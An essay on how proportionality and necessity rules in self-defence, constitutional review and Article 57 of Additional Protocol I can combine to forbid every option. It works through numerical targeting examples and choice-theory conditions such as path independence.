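# When No Option Is Lawful: Conflicting Proportionality and Necessity Rules, and What a Machine Advisor Should Do

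## What proportionality and necessity rules require

Proportionality and necessity are limits that law and ethics place on harmful acts. A proportionality rule forbids an act whose expected harm is excessive in relation to its expected benefit. A necessity rule forbids an act if a less harmful alternative would achieve the aim. Lawyers apply both rules to self-defense, legislation that restricts rights, and military attacks on targets near civilians. Usually a decision-maker can apply both without difficulty by looking for the least harmful way to achieve the aim and then checking that the aim is worth that harm. In some cases, however, the two rules together forbid every available option.

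Suppose a legal adviser is reviewing two plans for attacking an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. A heavy bomb would destroy the depot for good and probably kill some people in the nearest houses, which the adviser judges a serious harm but not an excessive one for so large a gain. A small missile would kill fewer people but close the depot only for an afternoon, and the adviser judges even those few deaths excessive for so small a gain. The missile therefore fails the proportionality rule. The bomb passes that rule but fails a strict reading of the necessity rule, because the missile would put the depot out of use with fewer deaths. The adviser has to report that both plans break a rule. The commander will want to know whether that means holding fire, and whether holding fire is itself lawful if shells from the depot are landing on people the commander has a duty to protect.

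Each plan here is an *option*, a complete course of action including its means and timing. Holding fire is also an option, and is an example of *abstaining*, which means not taking the kind of action the rules regulate.

### Self-defence and constitutional review

A person under attack may use force only if it is both necessary and proportionate. If a locked door would keep the attacker out, shooting the attacker is unnecessary. If only a shot would stop a thief from riding off on a bicycle, the shot may be necessary, but it could still be disproportionate to the loss of a bicycle. Philosophers disagree about how strict the proportionality limit is. Steinhoff, in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, rejects accounts that rule out lethal defence of property by appeal to the supreme value of life, and argues that they have implications few people would accept.

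The necessity rule also requires a moral judgement about who bears the harm, not just a comparison of how much harm each option causes. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan describes a victim who can either break the attacker's arm or inflict a lesser harm on an innocent bystander. He thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker has made himself liable to that injury and the bystander has not.

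In constitutional law the two limits belong to a longer test. Prussian administrative courts developed a version of it in the late nineteenth century to rein in the police, and the German Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to statutes that restrict basic rights. In its common form it has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure pursues a purpose that the state may pursue.
2. Suitability: the measure is capable of furthering that purpose.
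3. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve it.
4. Balancing: the gain is worth the cost to the people whose rights the measure restricts.

Lawyers often call the whole sequence "proportionality", although only the balancing step is a proportionality rule in the sense used here. This label has caused confusion. McMahan reports in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that in Canada it covers suitability, necessity and balancing together, and that some scholars have concluded that balancing adds nothing to the other two. He agrees with the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks balancing clearly adds something. For example, a night curfew might be the only way to end street noise altogether. It would then pass the necessity step, but it would still restrict people's freedom far more than ending the noise could justify.

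"Necessity" also has two uses. It can mean a justification for harm, as in military necessity or the criminal-law defence under which a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm may escape conviction. A necessity rule, by contrast, takes options away from someone who already has a justification.

### Article 57 of Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, governs armed conflicts between states. Its Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), pairs these duties with rules of customary law. Four of these provisions matter most here.

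Under the proportionality rule in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching it if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test applies to what the commander can expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The treaty gives no scale for "excessive". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes how American and NATO forces used a number, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which varied with the target from no expected civilian deaths to 30 for someone like Osama bin Laden. The United States officially abandoned it in 2018. Even if such a figure were a good measure of excess, it would not show whether another weapon would kill fewer people.

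**Minimisation, Article 57(2)(a)(ii).** This is the necessity rule of the law of armed conflict. The same planners must take all feasible precautions when choosing means and methods, "with a view to avoiding, and in any event to minimizing" incidental civilian harm. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law of cyber warfare, states explicitly that this duty applies even when the harm is not excessive, so a proportionate attack can still be unlawful.

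The duty to minimise civilian harm applies as much to the timing and angle of an attack as to the choice of weapon. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives examples. Allied air forces in the Second World War bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges along their length, so that a bomb released too early or too late would probably fall in the river rather than on houses.

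Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who has precise weapons must use them. Quéguiner concedes that most legal writers leave the choice to the attacker, and he quotes Danielle Infeld, who holds that the law only requires the result to be proportionate. If she is right, the adviser in the depot case can clear the heavy bomb. Quéguiner thinks this view is too narrow. He argues that states need not buy precise weapons but must use the ones they have whenever that is practically possible. The treaty text supports his view, since it covers the choice of "means" and excessive harm in separate clauses.

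The word "feasible" limits the duty but does not remove it. When the treaty was signed, the British delegation took the word to mean whatever was practicable in the circumstances, including circumstances relevant to military success. Critics thought this allowed attackers to put military interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations to its definition when it ratified the treaty. ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists two further considerations: whether alternatives are available, and whether the attacker needs to save certain weapons for later targets that are more important or more dangerous to civilians.

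Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can obtain "a similar military advantage" from any of several military objectives must choose the one where an attack would threaten civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that wants to cut enemy communications and can hit either a telephone exchange or the transmission lines at vital points far from any town. If the advantage is similar, it must hit the lines. He grants that two targets may seldom offer an identical advantage, but the treaty requires only a similar one.

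Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duty applies to the crews who carry out an attack as well as its planners. In April 1999, NATO aircraft had struck a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, the planners called off all further attacks.

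Article 57(2)(b) does not list the discovery of a less harmful method among the grounds for stopping an attack. This omission probably matters less than it seems to. In remarks published in IIHL (2021), a speaker at an International Institute of Humanitarian Law round table described the duty to take precautions as continuous, usually up to the moment of attack and sometimes during it. On that view, a commander who learns of a less harmful weapon an hour before the strike would have to reconsider.

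### Stand-alone and comparative rules

An adviser can check a *stand-alone rule* by looking at a single option, but whether an option satisfies a *comparative rule* depends on which other options exist.

One of McMahan's examples shows the difference between necessity and proportionality. A soldier fighting for an unjust cause is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 soldiers on the other side. They can stop him with either of two weapons, both certain to work. One would injure him temporarily, and the other would leave him in chronic pain for life. Using the crueller weapon would be wrong because the milder one is available. It would still be proportionate, since one man's lasting pain is not excessive when the alternative is 1,000 deaths. If they had only the crueller weapon, using it would be acceptable, even though its effects would be the same.

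The same difference shows up when the rules become formulas. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch a hypothetical targeting system, parts of which could serve as a decision aid for a human commander. They write *IH* for the incidental harm of an option and *MA* for its military advantage. An option is proportionate if

*IH / MA ≤ p*

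where *p* is the threshold of excess. Only one option appears in the formula. Their version of Article 57(3) needs two: if *x* and *y* offer about the same advantage and *x* does less harm, choose *x*. Their minimisation rule also compares options, and selects the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

That last formula is an interpretation. The treaty clause on minimisation mentions civilian harm but not military advantage. Kwik and his co-authors bring advantage in through the word "feasible", because a commander need not accept a precaution that gives up too much of the military gain. Under their ratio, the heavy bomb is preferable to the missile, which removes the adviser's difficulty at the depot. The difficulty remains if minimisation counts only civilian harm and the missile is a genuine alternative.

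| Rule | What the adviser has to examine | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality in self-defence; constitutional balancing; Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | The option's own harm and benefit | Stand-alone |
| Legitimate aim; suitability | The measure's purpose and its likely effect | Stand-alone |
| Necessity in self-defence; the constitutional necessity step; Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Other ways of achieving the aim | Comparative |
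| Article 57(3) | Other targets with a similar advantage | Comparative |
| Article 57(2)(b) | The target's status, and the option's own harm and benefit in the light of new facts | Stand-alone |

Calling proportionality stand-alone is a simplification. Measuring the good an act does requires knowing what would have happened without it, and a person who does not do the act will do something else. McMahan reviews several proposals for the right baseline in judging a resort to war. One is whatever the state would most likely have done otherwise, and another is the permissible alternative with the least good consequences. He finds seemingly decisive objections to each and now doubts that any general formula exists. A baseline drawn from the permissible alternatives would make proportionality partly comparative, since a change in the alternatives could change the verdict. In targeting, the natural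 baseline is the situation without the attack, which stays the same whatever other weapons the commander has.

A difficulty specific to comparative rules is deciding which options belong in the *comparison set*, the options against which the rule tests a given plan. Abstaining cannot normally be one of them. Holding fire causes no incidental harm by attack, so if it counted as an alternative, minimisation would forbid every attack that endangered a civilian, and the proportionality rule would be redundant. The set must therefore consist of options that achieve the aim. People can dispute whether closing a depot for an afternoon does that, and whether the set includes every feasible option or only those that are otherwise lawful. The second question matters a great deal at the depot, because the rule excludes the bomb on the ground that the missile is available, and the missile is itself unlawful.

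### Three situations that are easy to confuse

"There is no lawful option" can describe quite different predicaments.

Sometimes a decision-maker cannot lawfully achieve their goal but can lawfully do something less effective. The commander wants to destroy the depot, and no lawful attack would do that. But the commander could lawfully attack the empty road that leads to it, which would slow the supply of shells.

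Sometimes every action that the rules regulate would be unlawful, but abstaining is lawful. For example, if every attack on every available target would break some rule, the commander must hold fire. The law is clear in such cases, even though holding fire may lead to serious harm, even tragedy.

Sometimes every attack breaks a rule, and so does holding fire. Only then are the requirements *jointly unsatisfiable* in the full sense that no available option meets them all.

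Prohibitions on attacks cannot by themselves make every option unlawful where abstaining is possible. A commander who launches no attack complies with all of them, however many there are and however they interact. The duties in Article 57 to verify targets, choose careful methods and give warnings do not change this, because they bind a commander only in connection with an attack. The proportionality clause itself requires planners to "refrain" from disproportionate attacks. Every option can be unlawful only if some further rule forbids abstaining, which makes that rule a duty to act.

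The same holds in the other settings. If every draft of a law fails constitutional review, the legislature can leave the existing law as it is, unless the constitution requires it to protect someone. A private person can usually choose not to fight back, but a bodyguard may have promised to protect a client.

Abstaining also has to be possible, and in targeting it stops being possible once nobody can undo the use of force, a point Kwik and his co-authors call the "execution moment". This can come after the weapon is fired. Quéguiner recounts how a NATO pilot in 1999 fired on a radar, then noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon into a wood.

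Even a duty to act may not require an unlawful attack. Article 58 of the same treaty obliges each side to protect civilians under its control against the dangers of military operations, but only "to the maximum extent feasible", and a commander could fairly argue that an unlawful attack is not a feasible way of protecting anyone. A duty without that qualification would be harder to avoid, but the adviser at the depot would still have to determine whether the duty requires an attack or could be met by moving the people out of range of the shells.

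## How two options can rule each other out

The adviser at the depot reached a deadlock by judging one harm excessive and another acceptable. Replacing those judgements with numbers makes it easier to see which features of the case cause the deadlock and which changes would remove it. Suppose each option has a benefit *b* and a harm *h*, and is proportionate only if *h / b* is at most 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, since the law provides neither this threshold nor a unit for weighing military advantage against civilian deaths.

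Arithmetic is still a fair way to study the rules. In *The Logic of Proportionality*, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor argues that weighing a gain in one value against a loss in another means comparing approximate quantities, with or without figures, and that the comparison has to obey the laws of arithmetic. Precedent may also narrow the choice of threshold. *A Quantitative Approach to Proportionality* (Sartor, 2018) shows how the need for consistency with earlier decisions can constrain such assessments.

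### Case 1: an unlawful option blocks a lawful one

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Harm / benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the heavy bomb | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| B, the small missile | 3 | 2.4 | 0.80 |

Suppose the commander's aim requires a benefit of at least 3, which closing the depot for an afternoon just provides. Under a strict necessity rule, an option fails if another achieves the aim with less harm. The commander then has no lawful attack. B is disproportionate, because its ratio is 0.8. A is proportionate but unnecessary, because B also achieves the aim and causes a harm of 2.4 instead of 5.

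Now suppose the missile turns out to be faulty, so B is no longer available. A then passes both rules, even though the bomb, the depot and the nearby houses have not changed. A was unlawful before only because the commander could also have chosen B, which was itself unlawful.

B has this effect across a range of values. Any attack with a benefit of 3 and a harm between 1.8 and 5 is disproportionate but still blocks A. The effect disappears once B's benefit reaches about 8.3, because any attack with that much benefit and less harm than A is itself proportionate. Case 1 therefore depends on a generous view of what achieves the aim, under which an afternoon's closure counts as an alternative to permanent destruction.

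The same pattern can arise with a banned weapon, and a stricter view of the aim does not help there. Suppose the missile is replaced with option G, a chemical agent that a treaty prohibits. G has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, so it is easily proportionate, at 0.2, and is unlawful only because of the ban. But G achieves everything A achieves with less harm, so A fails the necessity rule. A court would probably not accept that an army could lawfully drop its bomb only if it had destroyed its illegal stock of the agent.

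A lawyer would probably reply that the necessity rule was never meant to count unlawful alternatives, and may well be right, but formal definitions of necessity do not always exclude them. Sartor's definition, for example, does not require the alternative to be lawful. Under it, a measure that sets back a protected value is necessary if it promotes a permissible goal and no alternative is at least as good for the goal and better for the protected value.

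Sartor's wider theory does point towards such a restriction. He distinguishes value-norms, which tell a legislature what to weigh, from action-norms, which rule out particular acts such as authorising torture. The legislature must do its weighing within the limits set by the action-norms. On this account, a law permitting torture could not count as an alternative to mass surveillance merely because it invaded fewer people's privacy, although it would count under the definition of necessity applied to security and privacy alone.

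### Case 2: two proportionate options block each other

A still has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 5. B is now a slightly smaller bomb with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 4.8. The ratios of harm to benefit are 0.50 and 0.53, so both options are proportionate. Neither uses a banned means.

Two comparative rules apply, in simplified versions of the comparisons that Kwik and colleagues draw from Article 57:

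- Least harm among similar benefits: an option fails if another has a similar benefit and less harm. Treat benefits as similar when they differ by no more than 1.
- Best ratio: an option fails if another has a lower ratio of harm to benefit.

A fails the least-harm rule, because B has a similar benefit and a lower harm of 4.8. B fails the best-ratio rule, because its ratio of 0.50 is lower than A's 0.53. If both rules bind, the commander may use neither bomb, although either would be lawful if it were the only one in the arsenal.

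The rules disagree because a move from A to B gives up 10 per cent of the benefit and saves only 4 per cent of the harm. More generally, if B does less harm than A and its benefit is similar but lower, the two rules conflict whenever

*h*<sub>B</sub> / *h*<sub>A</sub> > *b*<sub>B</sub> / *b*<sub>A</sub>

If B has a benefit of 9, the two rules conflict when its harm is between 4.5 and 5. Below 4.5 both rules favour B, and above 5 both favour A. The options are nearly equivalent within this narrow band, so the commander would lose little by picking either one. Case 2 is serious because each rule prohibits the option it disfavours, so a trivial difference between two otherwise acceptable attacks rules out both.

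One way to avoid the conflict is to deny that the best-ratio rule is law. This is a respectable position because the treaty's minimisation clause mentions only civilian harm. The ratio rule also forbids B, the option that harms fewer people, for the sake of a little more military advantage, which is strange for a rule meant to limit harm. But anyone who rejects the ratio rule needs another account of how much advantage a commander must give up to spare civilians.

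### Adding abstaining and a duty to protect

In both cases the attacks break a rule, but the commander can still comply with every rule by holding fire (option O). O has a benefit and a harm of 0, so its ratio is undefined, but the proportionality rule can also be written as *h* ≤ 0.6*b*, which O satisfies. O does not block A or B, because the comparison set includes only options that achieve the aim, and O does not achieve it.

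If there is also a duty to protect the people the depot's shells are hitting, and only an attack with a benefit of at least 3 would fulfil it, then O breaches that duty in both cases. In case 1, A is unnecessary and B is disproportionate. In case 2, each attack loses one comparison. No option in either case now satisfies all the rules.

A plea of necessity would probably not help. Under the law of state responsibility, a state can sometimes plead necessity to excuse a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The ICRC's *Necessity defence* explains that the law of armed conflict does not allow this excuse unless a rule expressly provides for it, because its rules already apply to emergencies.

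With the duty in place, the set of lawful options is empty exactly when every option that fulfils the duty either fails another stand-alone rule or loses a comparison. An option that fails only because of a comparison might become lawful if the comparative rules changed, but changing them can't help when the stand-alone rules exclude every option. For example, if the heavy bomb in case 1 had a harm of 7, its ratio would be 0.7, both attacks would be disproportionate on their own, and the duty would still forbid holding fire, so the stand-alone rules would exclude all three options.

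### The repair: screen first, then compare

The repair has two stages. The adviser first tests every option against the stand-alone rules and discards those that fail, then applies the comparative rule only to the options that remain.

At least one option passes every rule if at least one survives the first stage, the number of survivors is finite, and the relation "better than" has no cycles.

1. Pick any survivor. If no other survivor is better, it passes, and the search is over.
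2. Otherwise, move to a survivor that is better and ask the same question about it.
3. No option can turn up twice on this path, because returning to an earlier option would complete a cycle.
4. With *n* survivors, the path must end after at most *n* − 1 moves, and it can end only at an option that no survivor improves on. That option passed the stand-alone rules in the first stage and now passes the comparative rule as well.

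In case 1 with the duty to protect, the first stage removes B as disproportionate and O as a breach of the duty. It also removes the banned agent G. Only A remains, so no other option can rule it out. Without the duty, A and O both remain, and the commander may choose between them.

The condition that the number of options be finite is easy to meet in practice. It would fail if a commander with no deadline could always wait one more minute and spare a few more civilians, because every plan would then be followed by a better one. Acyclicity matters more. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) note in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* that a rule that selects the options no other option beats is guaranteed to select something only if the relation is acyclic. A comparison based on one number is always acyclic, since harm cannot keep falling and return to where it started.

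All the stand-alone rules, including the duty to protect, have to be applied before the options are compared. Suppose the aim still needs a benefit of 3 but the duty requires 5, because an afternoon's respite is not enough to protect the residents. A third attack, with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1.5, is proportionate and achieves the aim with less harm than A. An adviser who compares the attacks before checking the duty will discard A in favour of the third attack, then find that it fails the duty and have no option left. Checking the duty first rules out the third attack and leaves A.

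Targeting practice does not always review options in the order the repair requires. Kwik and colleagues place the choice between targets under Article 57(3) at an earlier planning stage than the proportionality test. An adviser who went through the stages only once in that order could drop a lawful target in favour of one that later proves disproportionate.

The repair does not work in Case 2. Both attacks survive the first stage, but B is better on harm and A is better on ratio. Each rule is acyclic by itself, but together they form a cycle with two members, so the proof no longer applies. The adviser could apply the rules one after the other, but the order would decide the result, and Article 57 does not rank its comparisons. Applying the least-harm rule first leaves only B, while applying the ratio rule first leaves only A.

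#### Should the comparison set contain only lawful options?

The proof shows that screening works, but the law might still require the wider comparison, which counts every feasible option. The wider comparison has some merit because, in case 1 without a duty to protect, it forces the commander to hold fire, which spares the people near the depot. Someone who thinks armies attack too readily might welcome that.

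This protection depends on which weapons the army happens to own. The residents are safe from the bomb while the army has an unlawful missile, and lose their protection when the missile breaks. Once a duty to protect applies, the wider set no longer gives the commander a reason to hold fire. It only makes the bomb unlawful too, so every option breaks a rule. For that reason, restricting the set to lawful options seems to me the better reading, though whether a wrongful alternative should count morally remains an open question.

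In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Thomas Hurka imagines a nation considering an immensely destructive war for a trivial cause, which would otherwise fight an even worse war with no just cause at all. If proportionality compared the first war with the second, the first would look acceptable because the second is worse. Hurka therefore leaves morally wrong alternatives out of the baseline. Leaving out unlawful alternatives also deals with case 1, where an unlawful alternative makes an acceptable act look bad.

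The set of alternatives needs other limits too. The United States could have spent the money for the 1991 Gulf War on development aid to Africa, perhaps with better results. Hurka argues that this did not make the war unnecessary, since aid was not another way to achieve the war's benefits. Sartor worries that reviewers will invent alternatives after the event and condemn a decision if one looks better. He would limit such review, for instance to choices that were unreasonable mistakes on the evidence available at the time.

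### Necessity as Pareto optimality

Another response is to change how the options are compared. One option is *Pareto superior* to another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no available option is Pareto superior to it. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, reads the necessity step of constitutional review in these terms. If two measures serve a goal equally well and one restricts a right less, choosing the milder measure improves one side's position without worsening the other's.

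Alexy's example is a German ban on puffed-rice sweets that consumers might have mistaken for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court held that a label would protect consumers just as well and restrict producers less, so the ban was unnecessary. Alexy also compares alternatives when he assesses suitability. The same court struck down a shooting test for people who wanted only a falconry licence. The test did nothing for the proper practice of falconry, so having no test was the better alternative.

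On a strict Pareto reading of the necessity rule, neither numerical case produces a deadlock. In case 1, A has the greater benefit and B the smaller harm, so neither option is Pareto superior and both pass the necessity rule. B fails proportionality, but A is lawful. In case 2, both bombs are lawful and the commander may choose either.

Case 1 could not arise with any other numbers either. Suppose A is proportionate and B is Pareto superior to it. Then B has at least as much benefit and no more harm, so its ratio of harm to benefit cannot be higher than A's, and B must be proportionate too. A disproportionate option can therefore never block a proportionate one. The proof does not cover G, the banned agent, which matches A's benefit at less than half the harm. G is therefore Pareto superior to A, so the adviser still has to screen out unlawful means.

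This reading makes the necessity rule very weak. Suppose an alternative to A has a benefit of 9.9 and a harm of 2.5. Choosing it would halve the harm and give up only one per cent of the benefit, but A still passes because it is Pareto optimal. Sartor recognises this gap and says that covering such cases needs a different notion of necessity, which he leaves to further research. Alexy's own wording is looser than strict Pareto optimality, since he compares means that are "broadly speaking, equally suitable". The attack with a benefit of 9.9 would fit that description, so A would fail the necessity test.

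Any such tolerance makes case 1 possible again. Suppose A has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, which puts it exactly at the threshold of 0.6, and B has a benefit of 9 and a harm of 5.9. If 9 is broadly equal to 10, B blocks A, even though B's own ratio of about 0.66 is above the threshold.

*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that Alexy's theory is a representative reconstruction of the German test, so it is safer to treat the Pareto reading as one theorist's proposal than as a summary of the case law.

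#### Using one scale for both rules

Hurka removes the gap by using the same measure for both rules. Under proportionality, an act's relevant benefits must outweigh its relevant harms by enough. Necessity requires comparing that balance with the balance for each alternative. He thinks this comparison is unavoidable because alternatives to war seldom achieve all the same goods, and some have their own dangers. For example, failed diplomacy may give an aggressor time to rearm.

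The threshold of 0.6 provides such a scale. Let an option's score be 0.6*b* − *h*. An option is then proportionate exactly when its score is zero or more. In case 1, A scores 1 and B scores −0.6. In case 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0.6. A scores higher in both cases. This ranking makes intuitive sense in case 1, where moving from B to A adds 7 units of benefit and 2.6 units of harm. The ratio of added harm to added benefit is about 0.37, which is below the threshold, so the extra harm is itself proportionate to the extra benefit.

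On this scale, any option that scores higher than a proportionate option must also be proportionate. But requiring the highest score has the same drawback as requiring the best ratio. In case 2, it forbids the smaller bomb because the larger one does more good.

Sartor's stricter definition of a balanced choice avoids this. An option fails only if some alternative does less harm to the protected value and is also better overall. In case 2, A is better overall but does more harm than B, so neither rules out the other. The attack with a benefit of 9.9 and a harm of 2.5 scores 3.44 and does rule out A, as it should. This definition fits the purpose of a necessity rule best of the comparisons considered here, but it requires a common scale for benefit and harm. A Pareto comparison only requires the adviser to know which option is better in each respect.

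The table applies each comparison separately, together with proportionality and the ban on G, and lists the attacks that remain lawful.

| Comparison | Case 1: A and B | Case 2: A and B | Banned means: A and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm that achieves the aim | None | B | None |
| Strict Pareto optimality | A | A and B | None |
| Less harm and better overall (Sartor) | A | A and B | None |
| Highest score (Hurka) | A | A | None |
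| Screening first, then least harm that achieves the aim | A | B | A |

Any of these rules must be worded carefully to handle ties. Hurka writes that a war is a last resort only if its net effect is better than that of any alternative. Taken literally, this means that two equally good plans would both fail, because neither is better than the other, though he presumably did not intend that. Requiring only that no alternative be better avoids the problem.

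Ties are common where lawyers grade harms coarsely. Alexy describes a three-point scale of light, moderate and serious, and holds that when the two sides weigh the same, the state is free to act or not. He finds a tie in a case about a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "cripple". The court saw serious harm to the officer and a serious interference with free expression, and let the damages for that insult stand.

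### The outcast condition

Choice theory, the study of how selections from different sets of options fit together, has a name for the consistency that case 1 lacks. Write *S(X)* for the options that a rule selects from a set *X*. The *outcast* condition, as Brandt and Harrenstein present it, requires that

if *S(X)* ⊆ *Y* ⊆ *X*, then *S(Y)* = *S(X)*.

Removing options that the rule did not select must not change the selection. Case 1 without a duty to protect violates this condition. The only lawful choice from {O, A, B} is O, but if B is removed, A becomes lawful too.

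Brandt and Harrenstein give an abstract example with the same structure, in which one option ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, but the first does not rank above the third. Here, holding fire ranks above the missile because a disproportionate attack is worse than none, and the missile ranks above the bomb because it achieves the aim with less harm. But holding fire does not rank above the bomb, which is proportionate. The ranking has no cycle, so at least one option always remains lawful. Because the ranking is not transitive, however, the missile can rule out the bomb even after holding fire has ruled out the missile.

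A rule like this gives different answers depending on how the adviser groups the options. Suppose that in the morning the adviser considers the missile and holding fire, and rejects the missile. In the afternoon only the bomb and holding fire remain, and both are lawful. If the adviser had considered all three together, only holding fire would have passed. *Path independence* is the requirement that the grouping makes no difference. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023), who study how firms choose among contracts, warn that without it the outcome can depend on the order of review, which leaves room for favouritism and manipulation. At the depot, a staff officer who opposed the bomb could block it by adding a missile plan that had no chance of approval.

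Path independence is equivalent to the outcast condition together with a second condition, that an option selected from a larger set is also selected from any smaller set that contains it. Case 1 meets the second condition, because removing other options can only remove ones that might have ruled out the selected option. It therefore fails path independence only because it violates the outcast condition. Screening first fixes this in case 1, because the remaining attacks are then compared only on harm, and a ranking by harm is transitive.

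Under some comparative rules, a rejected option can still affect which others are lawful, even after screening. Suppose we add C, with a benefit of 8 and a harm of 4.7, to the two bombs from case 2. All three are proportionate. Under the least-harm rule, B eliminates A and C eliminates B, which leaves C. But C cannot eliminate A directly, because benefits of 8 and 10 are not similar. If B becomes unavailable, A and C are both lawful. This is consistent with the proof, which showed only that some option would pass.

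When two comparative rules are applied in sequence, an option that is never chosen can change which option the commander must choose. Suppose we replace C with D, which has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 2.6, a ratio of 0.52, and apply the least-harm rule before the ratio rule. If B is available, it eliminates A in the first round and then loses to D on ratio, so the commander must choose D. Without B, nothing eliminates A in the first round, and A beats D on ratio, so the commander must choose A. Brandt and Harrenstein describe a diner who prefers apple pie to brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

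Such a switch is not always irrational. Brandt and Harrenstein discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a modest guest who will not take the largest piece of cake, so the guest's choice depends on which other pieces are on the plate. They reply that the guest is really choosing between pairs, each a piece of cake together with the pieces left for others. A defender of the wider comparison set could likewise say of the depot case that dropping the bomb with a missile in reserve is a different act from dropping it with nothing else to use. That is a good reason to count the missile if the commander could lawfully have fired it. But if firing it would have been unlawful, the defender still has to explain what difference the missile makes to the people in the nearest houses.

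## Whether every option can be wrong

The numerical cases left open whether an alternative that would itself be wrong can make another act wrong. The answer depends on the exact wording of the necessity rule, and it bears on whether a person can ever face a choice in which every option is wrong. Saying that every option is wrong is a stronger claim than saying that every option breaks a rule, because one moral rule may override another, and a person who breaks the overridden rule may have done nothing wrong.

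### Which alternatives should count

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka leaves wrongful alternatives out of the baseline for proportionality, but he states no such limit for necessity. Read literally, this means the bomb at the depot could be unnecessary because a banned chemical agent would have a better balance of benefits and harms. Hurka would presumably reject this conclusion. If a nation's readiness to do something worse cannot excuse what it does now, it would be just as strange to condemn that act because the nation could do something forbidden instead.

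The most familiar wording of the rule forbids an act if a less harmful means exists. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, thinks this is inadequate. He imagines soldiers who can save 100 civilians either by killing ten enemy soldiers, with a 99 per cent chance of success, or by using a method that is certain to work and spares the enemy but kills two bystanders. The second method kills fewer people, but McMahan thinks the soldiers should choose the first, because the enemy soldiers are liable to be killed and the bystanders are not. Leaving aside the burden on the person who acts, he concludes that the rule requires the morally best of the proportionate options.

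This definition already includes the screening step that fixed case 1, because it excludes disproportionate alternatives before comparing the rest. The banned agent might pass that step, but it would rarely be the morally best option, so it would rarely rule out anything else. The drawback is that an adviser has to answer most of the moral question before the rule can help.

Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), gives a more exact definition. A defender compares each option with every less harmful one and asks whether the extra protection justifies the extra risk of harm. For example, disarming an attacker might break her rib and have a 0.5 chance of success, while shooting her would kill her and have a 0.9 chance. Shooting is necessary only if the additional 0.4 chance of success justifies killing her instead of breaking a rib. Lazar judges this on the evidence a reasonable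 person would have at the time. He also weights the harms morally, so an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to an attacker.

His simplified arithmetic compares the weighted harm an option inflicts with the weighted harm it averts. As on Hurka's scale, a disproportionate alternative can then never rule out a proportionate option, so the missile could not make the bomb unnecessary. However, a treaty ban has no obvious place in this arithmetic, so the banned agent could still make the bomb unnecessary. Lazar describes proportionality as a first stage that picks out the options to which the necessity test then applies. Adding the other prohibitions to that stage, which his definition seems to allow, would remove the agent as well.

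### Last resort and innocent deaths

The decision to go to war has its own necessity rule, known as last resort. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, argues for abandoning it, because obeying it can kill more innocent people than a violent policy would. He finds four versions in the literature:

- Strict: a state must try every peaceful option before it goes to war.
- Necessity: a state may go to war only if nothing else can achieve its just cause.
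- Reasonable chance: a state must first give a fair trial to every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success.
- Reasonable: a state may skip a peaceful option that would fail, be disproportionate or do more harm than war.

The strict version is the easiest to reject. As Michael Walzer objected, a government can always try something else, so it would never reach the last resort. Trying hopeless options can also cause deaths. Aloyo thinks sanctions alone were unlikely to end the Syrian civil war within a reasonable time, but the strict version required governments to impose them before using force.

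His main objection also applies to the necessity and reasonable-chance versions. A country might have a just cause that it could achieve by war or by economic sanctions, with an equal chance of success, and might meet every other condition for a just war. The sanctions would kill twice as many people as the war, and twice as many innocents. All the versions that put peaceful means first would still require the sanctions. Aloyo thinks this must be a mistake, because what matters is how many innocent people suffer, how severely they suffer and whether anyone is liable to the harm, and not, in itself, whether the harm comes from violence.

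The example is more realistic than it looks. Aloyo cites Susan Allen and David Lektzian's finding that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy more than twice as much as major military conflicts did. He also cites high estimates of the deaths from UN sanctions against Iraq, though he notes that other researchers dispute them and does not claim that war would have been better. Even negotiations can be deadly. If talks to end the Rwandan genocide had needed two weeks, the killing would have continued throughout, and an armed intervention might have led to fewer innocent deaths.

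Aloyo concludes that only the war is permissible. Both policies would be wrong, however, if last resort stayed in force alongside a rule against avoidable deaths. Last resort would forbid the war because sanctions could achieve the same cause peacefully, and the rule against avoidable deaths would forbid the sanctions because the war could achieve it with half the deaths. This is the pattern of case 2, with violence as one measure and deaths as the other. Screening removes the sanctions if they are disproportionate by themselves, which makes the war permissible, but it changes nothing if both policies are proportionate.

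The country could still do neither, so it has no permissible option only if it also has a duty to act, as it might during a massacre.

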